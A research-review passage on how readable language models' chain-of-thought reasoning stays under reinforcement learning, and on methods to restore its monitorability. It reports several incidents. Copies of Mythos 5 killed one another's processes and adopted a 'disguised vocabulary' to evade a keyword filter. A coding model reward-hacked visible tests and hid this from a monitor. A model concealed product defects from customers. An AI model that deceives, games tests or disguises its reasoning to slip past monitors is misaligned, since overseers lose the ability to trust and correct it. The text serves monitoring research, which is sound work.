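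The step from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 offers a rough comparison. A reader citing the Opus 4.8 system card reports that the drop in exposure had no significant effect on how well the model concealed a side task, or on one of Guan and colleagues' monitorability tests. The exposure may have had little influence, or Opus 4.8 may have inherited its effects from earlier models' reasoning, in which case removing the exposure for one generation would change little. These tests also measure what a monitor can detect, so they don't show whether the text became harder to read.

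### Where Claude's readability gave way

Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is the clearest case of a Claude model becoming less readable. The *System Card* (2026) describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and clipped phrasing, and in rare cases almost completely illegible. Some people who tried the model before release also found its ordinary writing dense and hard to follow.

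The most extreme text came from a card puzzle used in reinforcement learning. Near the end of training, the model began its attempts in ordinary language, but in most attempts with long reasoning the text gradually became incomprehensible. The model strung words together with hyphens and used many arrows, playing cards and skull emojis. Someone who knows patience games can still understand parts of it. For instance, "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL" seems to mean that those three cards occupy all the spaces for setting cards aside. This looks more like a private notation for the puzzle than o3's strings of "illusions" and "marinade" do.

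Anthropic found illegible text in only a few training environments, and the model typically returned to a more normal style shortly before using a tool or answering a person. Clear writing therefore seems to have survived best where somebody would read it. Counting illegible attempts at each stage of training would show whether reinforcement learning caused the change or the model had always written this way in very long attempts.

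Mythos 5's reasoning was harder to read than Mythos Preview's, but Mythos 5 was generally worse at hiding its intentions on a test that asks a model to complete a hidden task while a monitor reads its reasoning. The two models had similar control over what they wrote in their reasoning. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, ranks that model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling its reasoning and completing hidden tasks unnoticed. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

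A model can also change its wording without any further training. In one incident during internal use, copies of Mythos 5 working on maths problems in a shared directory kept shutting down one another's processes. Anthropic reports that some copies wrongly blamed the shutdowns on a filter that searched their reasoning for keywords, and decided to use a "disguised vocabulary".

### Hidden pressure or a good start?

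Researchers offer two explanations for why some models' reasoning is readable. The first is that reasoning drifts away from readable English by default under outcome rewards, so a model that still writes tidy English after a lot of reinforcement learning has probably been under some pressure to do so, whether or not its developer knows. The second is that rewards for correct answers leave the style of reasoning largely open, so a model that starts with good habits and goes through well-designed training can keep those habits without enforcement.

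Supporters of the drift view claim that words gradually change meaning, as "watchers" and "aggregator" did during o3's reinforcement learning. They don't predict an alien language, and they think easy countermeasures probably exist. They say they had suspected pressure on Claude's reasoning for some time. The later discovery of the 8% error counts in their favour, although nobody has shown that the error made Claude readable.

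Supporters of the good-start view point to R1-Zero, whose reasoning they remember as much clearer than o3's. If outcome rewards naturally produced o3's style, they would expect at least one other company to have reached it by accident. They also question whether pressure reliably makes text clearer, since OpenAI's safety training trained o3's reasoning directly and seems to have made the repetition worse. Opponents reply that this training had o3 imitate examples, which is different from rewarding text that a grader rates highly.

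The two views disagree about only one of the four possible combinations of starting point and pressure:

| Start | Pressure on the reasoning | If drift is the default | If a good start is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readable | Yes | Mostly readable | Mostly readable |
| Readable | No | Word meanings drift | Mostly readable |
| Odd | Yes | Depends on the pressure | Depends on the pressure |
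| Odd | No | Odd | Odd |

R1 falls in the first row because DeepSeek gave it both good examples and a language reward, so its readability fits either view. Claude models after the 4.5 generation might have belonged in the second row, but the grading errors moved most of them towards the first. Outsiders don't know enough about how Google's and xAI's models were trained to choose a row for them. The meaning changes in o3 are the strongest evidence for drift, but it is hard to tell whether they belong in the second row or the fourth without knowing how readable o3's reasoning was when reinforcement learning began.

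Mythos 5 doesn't fit the strong form of either view well. It probably inherited readable habits, and graders occasionally saw its reasoning, yet some of its text became illegible. This suggests that starting with readable habits isn't always enough to keep reasoning legible. But most of its reasoning was still readable after extensive reinforcement learning, so any general drift must have been slow or hard to see.

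A developer could fill in the second row by taking one readable model, verifying that no grader sees its reasoning, and training several copies on outcomes alone. The developer would then check whether particular words still meant what they did before this training. If the copies stayed readable for thousands of steps, "unknown pressure" would no longer be a plausible explanation.

### What one model passes to the next

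Developers rarely run outcome-based training without interruption for many generations. They often start by training a new model on reasoning from an earlier one (a warm start), then return to reinforcement learning. If they select clear examples each time, they can remove some of the drift between generations. Similarly, the students in seeded iterated learning picked up their teachers' regular habits and few of their oddities.

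A warm start can also pass on problems. Redwood Research warns that if a model has learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, later models trained on that reasoning could partly inherit the habit. In an appendix to its post, Redwood adds that warm-start data may contain examples where a model clearly worked something out without writing it down. A filter for readable text would keep these examples because every sentence in them is clear.

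Later OpenAI models may have inherited o3's odd vocabulary in the same way. One participant in the debate about readable models suggests that, to save time, OpenAI trained the GPT-5 series largely on o3's reasoning or used it for a warm start. Another asked why OpenAI would not have filtered out the strange passages first. One suggestion was that nearly all of o3's transcripts contain some, so a clean set may not have existed. This is conjecture, and a common base model could also explain the shared vocabulary.

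OpenAI could distinguish the two explanations by looking at GPT-5 just before its reinforcement learning. If the model had copied o3's reasoning, the odd words should already be common at that point. If it only shared a base model with o3, they should be rare at first and spread during training.

### Restoring what training removed

Developers may also be able to repair a model's reasoning after other training has damaged it. Anwar and colleagues add a separate stage of training that rewards mutual information between the reasoning and the output. For each prompt, the model makes n attempts, each with its own chain of thought and output. Attempt i then earns

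reward = [log p(outputᵢ | reasoningᵢ) − log (average of p(outputᵢ | reasoningₖ) over all n attempts)] / length of outputᵢ

where p is the model's own probability for the output, given the prompt and a chain of thought. Suppose there are four attempts and each output is a single token. The model gives the first output a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning that led to it, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three chains of thought. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the probability were 0.3 after all four, the reward would be zero, because knowing which chain of thought came first would not help anyone predict the output.

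The method caps the reward for the most informative chains of thought in each group, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. The reward changes only how the model writes its reasoning, and a separate penalty on the output discourages private codes.

Monitorability can then improve in two ways. The model may behave as before but reveal more about what it is doing, which the paper calls revelation. Or it may switch to a different kind of reasoning that leads to different behaviour, which the paper calls replacement. Both occurred in a coding model that had learned to pass the visible tests without solving the problem, and to hide this from a monitor:

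| Model | Cheating solutions | Correct solutions | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, undetected cheating fell from about 85 in every 100 attempts to about 17. Most of that improvement came from the model cheating less often, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

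Another of the damaged models had been trained on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and included warnings that a monitor would read its reasoning. It denied the defect in 56% of the relevant test conversations, and the monitor caught 40% of those denials. After the repair, it denied the defect in 25% of the conversations, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials.

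The results were weaker for a model that had been trained to shorten its reasoning. On science questions, 200 steps of this training had lowered its monitorability from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. The repair recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The repair also raised the share of chains of thought containing a passage that clearly affected the answer from 37% to about 42%, but the margins of error overlap widely. There is therefore less evidence that the repair restores the model's reliance on its chain of thought than that it restores the information in it.

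Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning to Be Monitored* that mutual information can also reward details irrelevant to what a monitor is looking for. A chain of thought that lists every variable name in a program would help predict the program without revealing that it cheats. They instead train models to describe how a hint or other added information in the prompt affected them. In one version, a copy of the model receives extra guidance to write such descriptions, and the model learns to imitate its descriptions without the guidance.

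Fu and colleagues also show how uncertain measured gains can be. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 80% of the time with a hint and 20% without it. At least three quarters of the hinted answers then depend on the hint. If a monitor reports the hint's influence in 60% of the hinted answers, it could be catching from 47% to 80% of the answers the hint caused, because some of its reports may concern answers the model would have given anyway. Their training methods generally raised scores based on both the upper and the lower limit, but in one test the upper score rose by 12 points while the lower one fell by 6.

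A repair is most useful if it survives the next round of task training, but Anwar and colleagues leave testing this to future work. Their coding experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would. When they had one version of the model write code from another version's reasoning, most of the gain came from the repaired model's new reasoning, from which the damaged model would already have written correct code. The repair had mainly changed which reasoning the model tended to write, and training that rewards passing visible tests could shift that tendency back.

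The model with shortened reasoning would be a convenient test case. Its monitorability fell from 3.79 to 3.62 in the first 100 steps under the length penalty. Researchers could apply the same penalty to the repaired model and measure how fast its score falls. If the score falls just as quickly, developers would have to repeat the repair after every round of such training.
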